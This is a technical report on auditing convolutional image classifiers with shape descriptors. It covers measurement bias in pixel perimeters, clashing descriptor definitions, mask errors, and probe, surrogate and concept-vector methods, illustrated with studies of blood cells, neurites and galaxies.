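# Whether hand-computed shape descriptors can audit what a convolutional network relies on

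## What is a shape descriptor, and what would it mean to audit a network with one?

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns to sort images into categories from examples that people have labelled. Biologists use such networks on cells and shells, dermatologists on photographs of skin lesions, astronomers on galaxies, and particle physicists on the traces that collisions leave in a detector. A network can do any of these jobs accurately while the people who trained it are unsure which visual properties it uses, because nobody specified those properties.

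A shape descriptor is a number computed from an object's outline with a fixed formula. Circularity, for instance, is 1 for a perfect circle and lower for any other outline. The formula doesn't depend on the network, so a researcher can measure the objects separately and compare the measurements with the network's decisions. This comparison is one kind of audit, which means using evidence from outside the network to check which properties its decisions rely on.

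### From an image to a score

To a computer, a greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. A convolutional layer slides a much smaller grid of weights, often 3 × 3, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products to get one entry in a new grid, called a feature map. The same weights apply at every position, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. A layer has many of these small grids, called filters, and those in the first layer often come to resemble edge and blob detectors. After each convolution the network applies a simple non-linear step, such as setting negative values to zero. Pooling steps shrink the feature maps, typically by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. After several rounds, each remaining number depends on a large part of the image. A final layer computes a class score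 as a weighted sum of these numbers, and a threshold turns the score into a decision.

The weights start out random. Training adjusts all of them, over many passes through the labelled images, to reduce the errors. Suppose the task is to separate round cells from elongated ones, and the elongated cells also happen to have a grainier interior. Graininess is part of a cell's texture, the local pattern of brightness or colour on its surface, as distinct from its outline. Weights that respond to either the outline or the grain reduce the errors, so nothing in the procedure favours the outline, even though that is what the labels were meant to describe.

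Accuracy alone therefore cannot show what a network relies on. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) trained two networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of cars. The first was trained on ordinary pictures, and the second on the same pictures with a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top-left corner of every car. On test images with the marker, the second network scored 98.0% and the first 83.5%. On clean images, the second scored only 63.0% and the first 86.5%, so testing only on marked images would have favored the wrong network.

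The same thing happens in hospitals. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) includes a result from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who measured a classifier's performance separately on images with and without drains. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing), was 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without. A single overall figure would have hidden the weaker performance on patients without drains, whose condition has not yet been treated.

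The usual next step is a saliency map, a picture marking the image regions that most influence a network's score. The basic version calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. In Birchfield's experiment, the brightest point of the map fell inside the corner marker on 96% of marked images, so the method found the marker. It also fell there on 56% of clean images, where the corner held nothing unusual. But a corner marker is an easy case, because its location is enough to identify it. When the map highlights a cell, the highlighted region contains the cell's outline, texture and size together, and the map does not separate them, though a named measurement might.

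### The descriptors and their ideal values

Every shape descriptor starts from a mask, the set of pixels that a person or a program has judged to belong to the object. The brightness values inside the mask play no part in what follows. Five descriptors cover most of what audits use:

- Circularity = 4π × area ÷ perimeter². A circle encloses the most area for a given perimeter, so no other outline reaches 1.
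- Elongation = long axis ÷ short axis, equal to 1 for a circle. The axes here are those of the ellipse whose area is spread about its centre in the same way as the object's (in technical terms, it has the same second moments).
- Eccentricity = √(1 − 1 ÷ elongation²). It describes the same ellipse on a scale from 0, for a circle, towards 1, for a line.
- Solidity = area ÷ area of the convex hull, where the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the object. Indentations lower it.
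- Extent = area ÷ area of the upright rectangle that just contains the object.

A square of side *s* has area *s*² and perimeter 4*s*, so its circularity is 4π*s*² ÷ 16*s*² = π/4, or 0.785. The size cancels, as it does for any shape. A rectangle three units by one has area 3 and perimeter 8, so its circularity is 12π ÷ 64 = 0.589. An ellipse with half-axes of 3 and 1 has area 3π. Its perimeter has no simple formula but is about 13.36, so its circularity is about 0.66. The last row below is a plus sign made of five equal squares.

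| Shape | Circularity | Elongation | Eccentricity | Solidity | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.785 |
| Square | 0.785 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3:1 rectangle | 0.589 | 3 | 0.943 | 1 | 1 |
| 3:1 ellipse | 0.663 | 3 | 0.943 | 1 | 0.785 |
| Plus sign | 0.436 | 1 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.556 |

These values are for ideal outlines, and pixel masks give somewhat different ones. Even for ideal outlines, circularity alone does not show whether a shape is elongated, has corners or has a ragged edge, because each of these lowers it. The smooth ellipse, for example, has a lower circularity than the square. Extent depends on the object's orientation in the frame. Rotating the 3:1 ellipse by 45 degrees lowers its extent from 0.785 to 0.471 without changing its shape.

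Red blood cells show why an audit needs more than one descriptor. *How Not To Be A Circle* (Russ and Russ, 2017) compares a healthy cell with two diseased ones. Malarial infection lengthens the cell's perimeter but leaves it about as wide as it is long, so circularity changes while elongation hardly does. Sickle cell anaemia stretches the cell, which increases its elongation. Russ and Russ also found practically the same circularity in a violet and a dandelion, which nobody would confuse by eye. *Multi-Objective Software Suite of Two-Dimensional Shape Descriptors for Object-Based Image Analysis* (Baraldi and Soares, 2017) explains that many different objects can have the same value of any summary number, so no single descriptor can fully describe shape.

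### Why the idea appeals

The definitions of these descriptors are public. Rasband (2000), in *Circularity*, published the formula above as an add-on to ImageJ, a free program for analysing microscope images, and later versions have it built in. CellProfiler, a program for measuring cells in bulk, uses the same formula but calls it "form factor". The Python library scikit-image uses published definitions to compute axis lengths, eccentricity, solidity and extent from a mask. Two laboratories that start from the same masks can therefore agree on how elongated the cells are, even if they disagree about the network.

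The measurements are also independent of the network under audit. A saliency map is computed from the network's own weights, so a flaw in how the map summarises them can be mistaken for a property of the network. The formula for elongation uses neither the weights nor the scores. The measurements may still depend on another neural network, because one may have produced the mask. *SAFARI*, a package that computes 29 shape features, is built for images that an AI system has already divided into objects. Such a mask is acceptable for the audit as long as the network being checked played no part in the measurement.

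Shape descriptors also give answers that people understand. A haematologist can dispute the claim that the score rises with elongation, but not a claim about the 212th feature map.

The names of shape descriptors are less settled than their formulas. *Shape Characterization of Ferrous Burden Material of Blast Furnace Feed* (2025) compares published usage and shows that *circularity* can also mean perimeter ÷ √(4π × area), which grows as the object gets less round, and that *elongation* can mean the smallest width divided by the largest. Length and width can also be defined in different ways. Russ and Russ note that a square has a length-to-width ratio of 1 by one common method and 1.414 by another, which takes the diagonal as the length and the side as the width. An audit result for "elongation" is therefore of little use without the formula.

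Martin and Rosin's *Turning Shape Decision Problems into Measures* derives descriptors from yes-or-no questions about a shape. One question is whether every point inside the convex hull also lies inside the object, and the fraction of points that do is the solidity. Another is whether every corner of a polygon turns outward, and the fraction of corners that do is a different measure of convexity. For the plus sign, solidity is 0.714 and the corner measure is 8 out of 12, or 0.667. Both are legitimate, and the choice between them depends on whether the size or the number of the indentations matters. A fixed definition therefore guarantees that everyone measures the same thing, but not that it is what a pathologist means by "irregular", still less that it matches what a network's filters respond to.

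### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Take a network that sorts red blood cells into round and elongated, and suppose a researcher has measured the elongation of every cell from its mask. The case is close to real work. Xu, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2017), in *A deep convolutional neural network for classification of red blood cells*, trained a network on more than 7,000 images of single cells from eight patients with sickle cell disease, and separately calculated shape measurements from the cells' outlines. With both sets of numbers in hand, one might say any of the following:

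1. Elongation differs between the classes.
2. Elongation can be read from the network's internal activity.
3. Elongation tracks the network's scores.
4. The network relies on elongation.

Elongation would differ between the classes of blood cell even if the network did not exist. The difference shows that elongation was available as a clue during training, but so were other clues. Xu and colleagues report that their network could also tell oxygenated cells from deoxygenated ones by subtle differences in the texture inside them, so a network of this kind can detect features of a cell's interior as well as its edge.

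To find out whether elongation can be read from the network's internal activity, researchers train a probe, a second and usually simple model, to predict elongation from the numbers in one of the network's layers. If the probe predicts it well, that layer contains the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks internally, cautions that the information may be left over from earlier processing and that later layers may never use it. The same problem arises in brain research. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work by Grootswagers and colleagues, who could decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, though only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

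*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) showed under controlled conditions that a probe can assign importance to a property the network never learned to use. The researchers trained a convolutional network to classify skin lesions from images that never contained a particular artificial mark, a microscope lens pasted into the picture. They then probed it with images in which the mark appeared mostly alongside melanoma. The network could not have learned to use the mark, but its early layers encoded it because it was in the picture. As the researchers raised the correlation between mark and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance the probe assigned to the mark rose to as much as 12% of the total across all the properties tested, although the correct value was zero. The paper's own method, which estimates each property's contribution while allowing for the others and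 for the diagnosis, assigned the mark less than 1% in the last two layers.

Probes can also miss information that a network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer, a non-convolutional network that processes an image as a set of patches, trained to count objects. In the middle layers, a probe recovered the count poorly from the object patches, but replacing the activity there with activity from another image flipped the answer. In the final layers, a probe could read the correct count more than 90% of the time, but the same replacement left the answer unchanged. A researcher who fails to find elongation with a probe has therefore not shown that the network ignores it.

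A correlation between elongation and a network's scores does not show that the network relies on elongation, though it is the finding most easily mistaken for reliance. Suppose one network's score depends only on elongation and another's only on how grainy the cell's interior is. If every elongated cell in the collection is grainy and every round cell is smooth, the two networks sort the cells identically, and elongation correlates with both sets of scores. Measuring more such cells, or measuring them more precisely, would not show which property each network uses. Graininess here is a confound, a property that varies with the measured one and could produce the same result.

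A network relies on a property if changing that property alone would change its score, so an elongated cell with a smooth interior would separate the two networks. The main difficulty is changing one property alone. Stretching a circle into a 3:1 ellipse of equal area also lowers its circularity from 1 to 0.66, so the experiment changes two descriptors. Stretching the whole photograph also stretches the grain. For some pairs of properties, it is impossible to change one in an image while holding the other fixed, and an audit can then establish at most that the network relies on the pair.

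An audit is meant to establish the fourth claim, which is needed to predict how the network will behave on cells from another hospital, where the grain may look different and the outlines may not. Comparing a table of measurements with a table of scores directly tests only whether elongation differs between the classes and whether it tracks the scores. Reliance concerns what the network would do if someone altered a cell, and producing these tables doesn't involve altering any cells.

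## How accurate and how independent are the measurements?

The formulas for circularity and the other descriptors assume a smooth outline, but a mask is made of square pixels, so its boundary is a staircase whose length has to be estimated somehow. Area is fairly easy to measure, while perimeter is much harder. Luengo (2015), in *Tutorial on Image-Based Measurement*, explains that counting the pixels inside an object gives an unbiased estimate of its area. For a disc, the relative error of this estimate falls as the radius to the power −3/2, so quadrupling the radius cuts the error to an eighth.

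### Counting pixel edges

The simplest estimate of perimeter counts the pixel edges along the boundary. For a disc with a radius of *r* pixels, these edges span the full width twice and the full height twice, so they total 8*r*, although the true perimeter is 2π*r*, or about 6.28*r*. The disc's circularity therefore comes out at 4π × π*r*² ÷ (8*r*)² = π²/16 ≈ 0.617 instead of 1. The method measures the perimeter of a square aligned with the grid exactly, so the square gets its correct circularity of 0.785 and is wrongly rated as rounder than the disc.

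Finer pixels do not help, because the steps get smaller but more numerous and the total is still 8*r*. For any outline without indentations, the pixel edges add up to the perimeter of the upright rectangle that just contains the object. When that rectangle is a square, the computed circularity equals π/4 times the extent, so it no longer measures roundness. For example, turning a square by 45 degrees halves its extent, and its computed circularity drops from 0.785 to 0.393.

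In *Measuring perimeter of a discrete object*, Sladoje calls the result a large overestimate and gives an alternative, chain coding. This method adds up the steps between the centres of successive boundary pixels, counting 1 for a horizontal or vertical step and √2 for a diagonal one. Luengo notes that these lengths still overestimate the perimeter and that replacing them with 0.948 and 1.340 removes the bias. A later scheme uses 0.980 and 1.406 and subtracts 0.091 for every change of direction.

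### Small objects and rough ones

A path through pixel centres runs half a pixel inside the real boundary, while the area includes the whole of every pixel. Dividing a full-sized area by the square of a shortened perimeter makes the circularity too high. Steve, in *Revised Circularity Measurement in regionprops (R2023a)*, a post on the blog of the company that makes the technical-computing program MATLAB, demonstrates the problem with a 61-pixel square tilted by 45 degrees. His three ways of tracing it give very different circularities:

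| Path round the tilted square | Perimeter | Circularity |
|---|---|---|
| Along the pixel edges | 44 | 0.396 |
| Straight across the tips of the steps | 32.3 | 0.735 |
| Through the pixel centres | 28.3 | 0.958 |
| Ideal square | 31.2 | 0.785 |

The smallest objects produce impossible values. In the forum thread *perimeter used by regionprops*, someone asked about the perimeter of 3.556 that MATLAB's regionprops function gave for a block of 2 × 2 pixels. The person answering could not explain the number, but the scheme with the corner correction reproduces it as four steps of 0.980 minus four corners of 0.091. This perimeter gives the block a circularity of almost 4, when the maximum should be 1.

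MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, kept its method of tracing the boundary but added a correction in 2023. MATLAB now multiplies circularity by (1 − 0.5 ÷ *r*)², where *r* is the radius in pixels of a disc with the same area as the object. According to this formula, the old values were about 23% too high for a disc of radius 5, 5% too high at radius 20 and 2% too high at radius 50. Steve reports that the correction worked for a broad range of shapes but did not help with some whose true circularity was below about 0.2. Two laboratories can therefore publish different circularities for the same masks if one uses an older version of MATLAB.

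The bias also makes circularity depend on size, even though it is meant to measure only shape. If diseased cells are smaller than healthy ones but have the same shape, uncorrected circularity will differ between the two groups.

Lehmann and Legland (2012), in *Efficient N-Dimensional surface estimation using Crofton formula and run-length encoding*, tested a method that estimates perimeter without tracing the boundary. It lays parallel lines across the object in two or four directions and counts how often they cross the boundary. Longer boundaries produce more crossings, and the Crofton formula converts the count into a length. On discs, this estimate approached the true perimeter as resolution increased, and did so faster with four directions than with two. MATLAB's estimate at the time did not approach the true perimeter. Lehmann and Legland also drew 100 ellipses with half-axes of 4 and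 2 pixels, at random positions and angles, and computed the square root of circularity. The true value for such an ellipse is 0.917, but some results were above 1.

Russ (2018) points out in *The Problem of Perimeter* that most natural boundaries show more irregularities as magnification increases, so the measured perimeter depends on the resolution. No estimator can remove this dependence. Circularities of ragged cells are therefore comparable only if the images have the same resolution and preprocessing. Preprocessing matters because smoothing moves curved edges inwards. In one of Luengo's examples, blurring an object and thresholding it again reduced its area from 4,421 pixels to 4,101, a loss of 7%.

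Elongation, solidity and extent do not use the perimeter, so they avoid most of these errors. An auditor should rely on them more than on circularity, particularly for objects only a few dozen pixels across.

### One value for different shapes

Circularity is ambiguous even when measured perfectly, because stretching a shape and roughening its edge both lower it. If a disc's edge is roughened until the outline is 23% longer, with the area unchanged, its circularity falls to 1 ÷ 1.23² = 0.661, almost the same as that of a smooth 3:1 ellipse. If a network's score rises as circularity falls, an auditor also needs to measure elongation to tell whether the score is higher for stretched cells or ragged ones.

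Using more descriptors reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. *Automated Classification of Cell Shapes* (2024) reports a test on 100,000 computer-generated noisy outlines in five classes: circular, elliptical, teardrop, triangular and irregular. A classifier given 23 simple descriptors performed well, but one given 32 numbers recording how each outline departs from the average outline did better, reaching 99.0% accuracy. The disadvantage of these numbers for an audit is that they have no everyday names.

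The same researchers then applied a similar classifier to real brain cells, and it found no round ones. They suspect that some of the synthetic teardrops and ellipses were nearly circular. So good results on clean synthetic shapes are weak evidence about real cells.

### One name for different formulas

Two recent biological studies use "solidity" for different quantities. Hollister, Paz-García and colleagues (2025), in *Genes, shells, and AI*, compared the shells of genetically distinct limpet populations and defined solidity as area ÷ area of the convex hull, as in this report. Hakoshima, Tobino and Nakajima (2026), in *Effects of model architecture and learning strategies on deep learning-based recognition*, measured flocs, the clumps that form in activated sludge at sewage works, and their appendix defines solidity as the perimeter of the convex hull ÷ the perimeter of the object.

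The limpet and sludge formulas can give very different values for the same shape. If a disc has a hairline slit from its edge to its centre, the limpet formula gives nearly 1, because it responds to missing area and the slit removes almost none. The sludge formula responds to extra perimeter, and the slit adds two radii, so it gives π ÷ (π + 1), or about 0.76.

It is also unclear which formula produced the sludge numbers, so anyone repeating the study would need the code. Hakoshima and colleagues state that they computed their descriptors with regionprops, which has its own output called solidity. Amith Kamath noted in a forum thread, *Which one is best for calculating circularity*, that this output is the ratio of areas.

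Other names clash too. In the manual for the image-analysis software CATALYST, CATALYST's *Geometrical attributes*, the sludge study's "solidity" appears as "convexity", and circularity lacks the factor 4π, so a perfect circle scores 0.080. Here is what several published formulas give for the five-square plus sign:

| Name | Formula | Used by | Plus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | area ÷ hull area | Hollister and colleagues | 0.714 |
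| Solidity | hull perimeter ÷ perimeter | Hakoshima and colleagues | 0.805 |
| Convexity | hull perimeter ÷ perimeter | CATALYST | 0.805 |
| Circularity | area ÷ perimeter² | CATALYST | 0.035 |
| Roundness | √(4π × area) ÷ perimeter | Lehmann and Legland | 0.661 |
| Roundness | 4 × area ÷ (π × long axis²) | Hakoshima and colleagues | 0.823 |

### Where the mask comes from

Errors in a mask carry over to every descriptor computed from it. Large studies rarely use hand-drawn masks. Hollister and colleagues used one neural network, YOLOv8, to find each object and another, Segment Anything, to outline it. Their methods section describes no comparison between these masks and hand-drawn ones. Neither network was the classifier under study, so the measurements were independent of the classifier in that narrow sense. But a segmentation network, which labels each pixel as object or background, also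 learns from images and may rely on texture.

Zhang and Mazurowski (2023) tested this in *Convolutional Neural Networks Rarely Learn Shape for Semantic Segmentation*, using artificial images of polygons. They trained a common type of convolutional segmentation network to pick out target polygons and controlled which clues identified the targets. They scored the network's masks by overlap, which is the area shared by the network's mask and the correct mask divided by the area covered by either one. A perfect score is 1.

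When only the outline distinguished the targets, the network learned the outline. Its overlap was 0.993 on ordinary test images and 0.967 after the researchers replaced the textures with unfamiliar ones. When the targets also had distinctive textures, its overlap on ordinary images was similar, at 0.990, but it fell to 0.288 when only the outline could identify the targets. Rotating or flipping the targets with their textures intact lowered it only to 0.900. In this case the network had learned mainly the texture, which could not be detected from its score on ordinary images.

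The effect on real images varied. A network trained on breast scans from one manufacturer's MRI machines had an overlap of 0.853 on similar scans and 0.761 on scans from another manufacturer. Training it on images with altered textures raised the overlap on the other manufacturer's scans to 0.823. For lungs in CT scans, testing on a different collection of patients lowered the overlap only from 0.982 to 0.962, and altering the training textures made no difference. Zhang and Mazurowski think that lung tissue looks distinctive in any collection, so texture is a dependable clue there.

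These results bear on audits less directly than the paper's title suggests. The polygon experiments tested how a network decides which object to mark, and a network can find a cell by its grain and still trace the edge accurately if the grain stops at the edge. Zhang and Mazurowski also counted a rotated polygon as a different shape, although rotation leaves circularity and elongation unchanged. They tested only convolutional networks and left transformers, the design Segment Anything uses, to future work. The study shows that a high overlap score on familiar images is not enough to rule out masks that follow texture, but it does not show that the limpet masks are wrong.

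Such masks could make a classifier appear to rely on shape when it relies on grain. Suppose that in one class of round cells the grain fades out towards two opposite sides, and the segmentation network leaves out the smooth parts. The masks for that class would be too narrow, so the measured elongation would be high. The scores of a classifier that responds only to grain would then correlate with measured elongation, although none of the cells are elongated.

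### When a network measured circularity better than the masks did

An experiment on cell nuclei shows how poor automatic measurements can be. Hou, Samaras and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Networks with Smooth Adaptive Activation Functions for Regression*, used about 1,000 images of nuclei from glioma, a brain cancer, and computed the correct circularity of each nucleus from reference masks. They then tried to estimate circularity from the images, both by the usual method of segmenting each nucleus automatically and applying the formula, and by training convolutional networks to output circularity directly, without making a mask.

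| Method | Error | Correlation with the correct circularity |
|---|---|---|
| Formula applied to automatic masks | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| Standard network | 0.623 | 0.611 |
| Best network | 0.483 | 0.649 |

The best network, which used the paper's own type of activation function, beat the masks on both measures. A standard network had a higher correlation than the masks but a slightly larger error, so the advantage depended partly on the network's design. The researchers do not give units for the error, and an error of 0.609 would be very large for a quantity that runs from 0 to 1, so only the comparison between methods is informative. Segmentation has improved since 2016, and current tools would probably do better on the same nuclei.

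The error came from the masks, because the formula would by construction have had zero error with perfect masks. If a classifier's score followed the true circularity of nuclei exactly, an auditor who measured circularity from masks this poor would find a correlation of only about 0.49 with the scores, provided the mask errors were unrelated to them. Circularity would seem to account for about a quarter of the variation in the scores, when it actually accounts for all of it.

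If the better network were used as the measuring instrument, the measurements would no longer come from a fixed formula applied to an outline. The network might have reached its correlation of 0.649 partly through texture that tends to occur in round nuclei, and an audit would then use one unexplained network to check another.

### Checks an auditor can run

The easiest check is to draw discs, squares and ellipses with known values, at the same size in pixels as the real objects, and measure them with the software that the audit will use. scikit-image's *Measure perimeters with different estimators* supplies code for part of this check, which rotates a square and a disc in small steps and plots four perimeter estimates against the true value. An estimate that changes as the square turns will also change with a cell's orientation on the slide.

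To measure mask errors, the auditor asks someone who does not know the network's scores to outline the objects in a random sample from each class, then computes the descriptors from both the hand-drawn and the automatic masks. Hou and colleagues' comparison is a good model, but the auditor should also report the error separately for each class. If the automatic masks are too narrow in only one class, an overall average will partly hide the error that matters most. Having two people outline the same objects shows how far the hand-drawn masks can be trusted.

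Repeating the segmentation with other settings or another program shows how much the measurements depend on those choices. Himberg and Sengupta (2026) used their own open-source software to remeasure two tumour nodules from an earlier publication in *A geometry-first tutorial for time-resolved morphological analysis with PyPETANA*. Converted to circularity, the published value for the compact nodule was 0.89, and theirs were 0.80 and 0.82. For the irregular nodule, the published value was 0.35, and theirs were 0.30 and 0.33. The gap between the nodules is far larger than these discrepancies, so the compact nodule is rounder in either set of measurements. A difference of 0.05 between two classes would not be reliable if different people had segmented them. Himberg and Sengupta also recommend inspecting each outline drawn over its image and saving the settings so that others can repeat the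 measurement.

To find out whether the masks follow texture, the auditor can add noise to the images or alter their brightness and contrast, without moving any edges, and then segment them again. The descriptors should barely change. If they shift more in one class than in the other, the masks depend on texture.

These checks yield a measurement error, which the auditor should publish beside the result. For random errors, Luengo suggests that the squared error be between 0.1 and 0.5 times the squared natural variation among the objects, with both expressed relative to the mean. He wants to avoid needless precision, but an audit should aim for the lower end because random error weakens the correlation between a descriptor and a network's scores. The correlation shrinks by about 5% at a ratio of 0.1 and by 18% at 0.5, where a true correlation of 0.90 would appear as 0.73.

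## How much of a network's decision can the measurements account for?

If the measurements are reliable, an auditor can compare the descriptor values with the network's scores for the same objects, most simply by correlating one descriptor with the scores. To find how much several descriptors account for together, the auditor can use a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to reproduce the scores from the descriptors. The auditor can also find a regression concept vector, a direction in the network's internal activity along which a measurement increases, and calculate how the score changes along it.

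In an early study, *Sensitivity of CNN image analysis to multifaceted measurements of neurite growth*, Vecchi, Mullan and colleagues (2023) tried all of these on one network, NeuriteNet, which they had built to compare groups of nerve cells.

### Nerve cells on a ridged surface

Vecchi and colleagues grew sensory nerve cells from mice, whose thin branches, called neurites, tend to follow ridges. Some cells grew on a plain surface and others on one with parallel ridges repeating every 50 micrometres. The researchers trained a network, NeuriteNet, to identify from a microscope image which surface a cell had grown on. It outputs a score from 0 (plain) to 1 (ridged), with the threshold at 0.5. The researchers divided 2,604 images into five groups and trained five copies of the network, testing each on the group left out of its training.

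They also picked about 240 cells at random and traced every neurite by hand with tracing software. The tracings gave six measurements per cell: total length, number of branches, branches per 100 micrometres, variation in branch length, and two measures of alignment. The alignment index is the total neurite length divided by the length covered in the direction of the ridges. It is 1 for a neurite straight along the ridges and 1.41 for one at 45 degrees to them. Alignment variation is how much this index differs among the branches of one cell. These measurements come from traced lines rather than a mask, so they are not strictly shape descriptors, but an audit can use them in the same way.

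NeuriteNet classified 95% of the images correctly. A plain version, without the extra connections that let NeuriteNet combine fine and coarse detail, got 83% right. A linear classifier that received only the six measurements got 81%, so the measurements contain almost as much usable information as the plain network extracted from the pixels. The gap between 81% and 95% is a poor estimate of what the measurements miss, because the linear classifier learned from about 190 cells at a time, while each network learned from about 2,080 images.

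Two classifiers with similar accuracy can make different decisions. An 83% classifier and an 81% classifier would disagree on 36% of cells if they never misclassified the same cell. To compare decisions, the auditor has to use the scores.

### One measurement at a time

Vecchi and colleagues calculated the correlation between each measurement and NeuriteNet's score. The table below lists the absolute values of these correlations. Its last column gives the concept vector result, which is discussed later.

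| Measurement | Median, plain surface | Median, ridged surface | Correlation with score | Sensitivity in the five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment index | 1.47 | 1.24 | 0.53 | Same direction in all five |
| Alignment variation | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.30 | Same direction in all five |
| Number of branches | 12 | 8 | 0.14 | Inconsistent |
| Branches per 100 µm | 1.55 | 1.20 | 0.14 | Inconsistent |
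| Total length | No clear difference | No clear difference | 0.05 | Inconsistent |
| Branch length variation | No clear difference | No clear difference | 0.05 | Inconsistent |

Cells on the ridged surface had a third fewer branches, yet the number of branches hardly followed the score.

The correlation of 0.53 for the alignment index is harder to interpret. A network that is right 95% of the time gives most cells on the ridged surface a high score and most of the others a low one, so any measurement that differs between the surfaces will correlate with the score to some extent, whatever the network relies on. The scores behind these correlations are also averages over all five networks, four of which had trained on the image in question. This makes the problem worse, because training pushes an image's scores towards its label. When Vecchi and colleagues plotted the alignment index against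 scores from held-out images only, the two still clustered together.

A better test is to calculate the correlation within each class. If better-aligned cells also get higher scores among the cells on the ridged surface alone, the label cannot explain the correlation, although a less obvious confound still could.

The same problem arises when researchers compare a measurement with how often the network is right. *Galaxy mergers classification using CNNs* (2025) plots the performance of three networks that pick out merging galaxies against how stretched each galaxy looks. Precision, the share of galaxies labelled as mergers that are mergers, rose with stretch over most of the range. The paper explains that the more stretched groups also contained a higher proportion of mergers, which raises precision by itself. For example, a network that catches 80% of mergers and wrongly flags 20% of other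 galaxies, however stretched they are, would have a precision of 63% in a group where 30% of the galaxies are mergers and 90% in a group where 70% are.

Vecchi and colleagues repeated the exercise on a smaller set of 178 images, in which a drug had shortened the neurites of about half the cells. The median length of the longest neurite was 379 micrometres in those cells and 664 in the others. NeuriteNet classified 80% of the images correctly, and length alone was enough to classify 74%. The correlation between length and the network's score was only 0.39, although length was the difference the researchers expected the network to find.

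### Fitting a surrogate to the scores

Correlations taken one at a time count the same information twice when the measurements overlap, as the two alignment measures probably do. A surrogate avoids this by using all the measurements together. Vecchi and colleagues first replaced each measurement by its rank, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that a few extreme cells could not dominate. They then fitted a weighted sum of the six numbers to NeuriteNet's score on four-fifths of the cells and predicted the score of the remaining fifth, rotating until every cell had had its turn. The result is the share of variance explained:

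explained variance = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors ÷ variance of the scores)

R² is 100% if the surrogate reproduces every score and 0% if it does no better than guessing the average. It was 39.6% for NeuriteNet and 33.3% for the plain network. Squaring the alignment index's correlation of 0.53 suggests that the index alone would account for about 28%, so the other five measurements add perhaps 12 points for NeuriteNet. This split is rough because the two calculations used somewhat different sets of cells.

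Vecchi and colleagues conclude from the two percentages that NeuriteNet's analysis is closer to the tracings than the plain network's. The evidence is weak because the gap is 6 percentage points and, with 240 cells, the standard error of a figure near 40% is about 5 points. Scoring the same cells with both networks makes the gap somewhat more certain than this standard error suggests, but the paper gives no uncertainty range for it.

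The 39.6% also depends on the type of surrogate. Suppose a network relied only on the alignment index, and its score jumped from 0 to 1 as the index passed its median. A straight line fitted to the ranked index would explain only 75% of the variance, because a line cannot fit a jump. Networks trained to separate two classes often behave similarly, so a linear surrogate should not be expected to explain 100%. An auditor can fit a more flexible surrogate, such as a set of decision trees, or compare rankings instead of values. Particle physicists compare rankings with average decision ordering, which measures how often two scores put a pair of objects from different classes in the same order.

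Even if a surrogate built from descriptors closely matched a network's decisions, that would not show that the network relies on those descriptors, because a confound can produce a close fit just as it can produce a correlation. *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant* (2026) describes an attempt to imitate an AI system that grades students' graphs, using a second network trained on its grades. The imitation was poor, but the paper adds that even close agreement would not have shown that the two relied on the same features of the image.

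### A direction inside the network

Correlations and surrogates use the network's scores but not its internal activity. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, proposed a way to connect a measurement to that internal activity. Their method extends an earlier one that handled only yes-or-no properties, such as whether an image contains stripes.

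The method starts with a probe, here a linear regression that predicts the measurement from one layer's activations. The regression's weights form the regression concept vector. If the measurement is elongation, the vector points towards the activations that the layer produces for more elongated cells.

Next, the auditor calculates the gradient of the score, which is how much the score would change if each number in the layer increased slightly. The auditor then multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the concept vector and adds up the products to get the sensitivity. Suppose a layer has two numbers, the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient for one image is (0.5, −0.2). The sensitivity is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so the score rises as the activity moves towards "more elongated". A negative sensitivity would mean the score falls.

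Each image has its own sensitivity, and Graziani and colleagues combine them into a bidirectional relevance score:

Br = R² × (mean sensitivity ÷ standard deviation of the sensitivities)

R² is the share of the measurement's variation that the regression explains. With an R² of 0.6 and sensitivities that have a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.14, Br is 1.2. If the sensitivities varied four times as much from image to image, Br would be 0.3. A large score therefore requires that the layer encodes the measurement well and that the network responds to it in much the same way for every image. Graziani and colleagues divide all the scores by the largest, so that the results lie between −1 and 1.

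Graziani and colleagues tried the method on a network that detects breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. From 300 separate image patches with hand-marked nuclei, they computed the average area, eccentricity and Euler number of the nuclei (the Euler number depends on how many holes an object has), along with three measures of texture. Two of the texture measures stood out. "Contrast" pushed the score towards cancer (Br = 0.25), and "correlation", which is high when neighbouring pixels have related brightness, pushed it away (Br = −1). Eccentricity and Euler number had Br values near zero, and the researchers suspected that the vectors for these two measures were random directions. This is weak evidence that the network ignored the shape of nuclei, because each patch had only one average eccentricity, which a few strongly stretched nuclei among many round ones would barely change.

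Vecchi and colleagues applied the same method to the last convolutional layer of each of their five networks. In all five, a lower alignment index and lower alignment variation pushed the score towards "ridged". The effects of the other four measurements differed in direction from one network to another.

The agreement among the five networks is more convincing than the size of the Br scores. The regression fitted 128 weights, one for each number the layer produces per image, to at most 240 cells. Such a regression would explain about 54% of the variation in random numbers on the cells used to fit it, and the paper describes no test of this step on held-out cells. R² is therefore a poor guide here to whether the layer encodes a measurement. A meaningless direction would give the same sign in all five networks only about one time in sixteen if the networks were independent, but they are not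 quite independent because any two share most of their training images.

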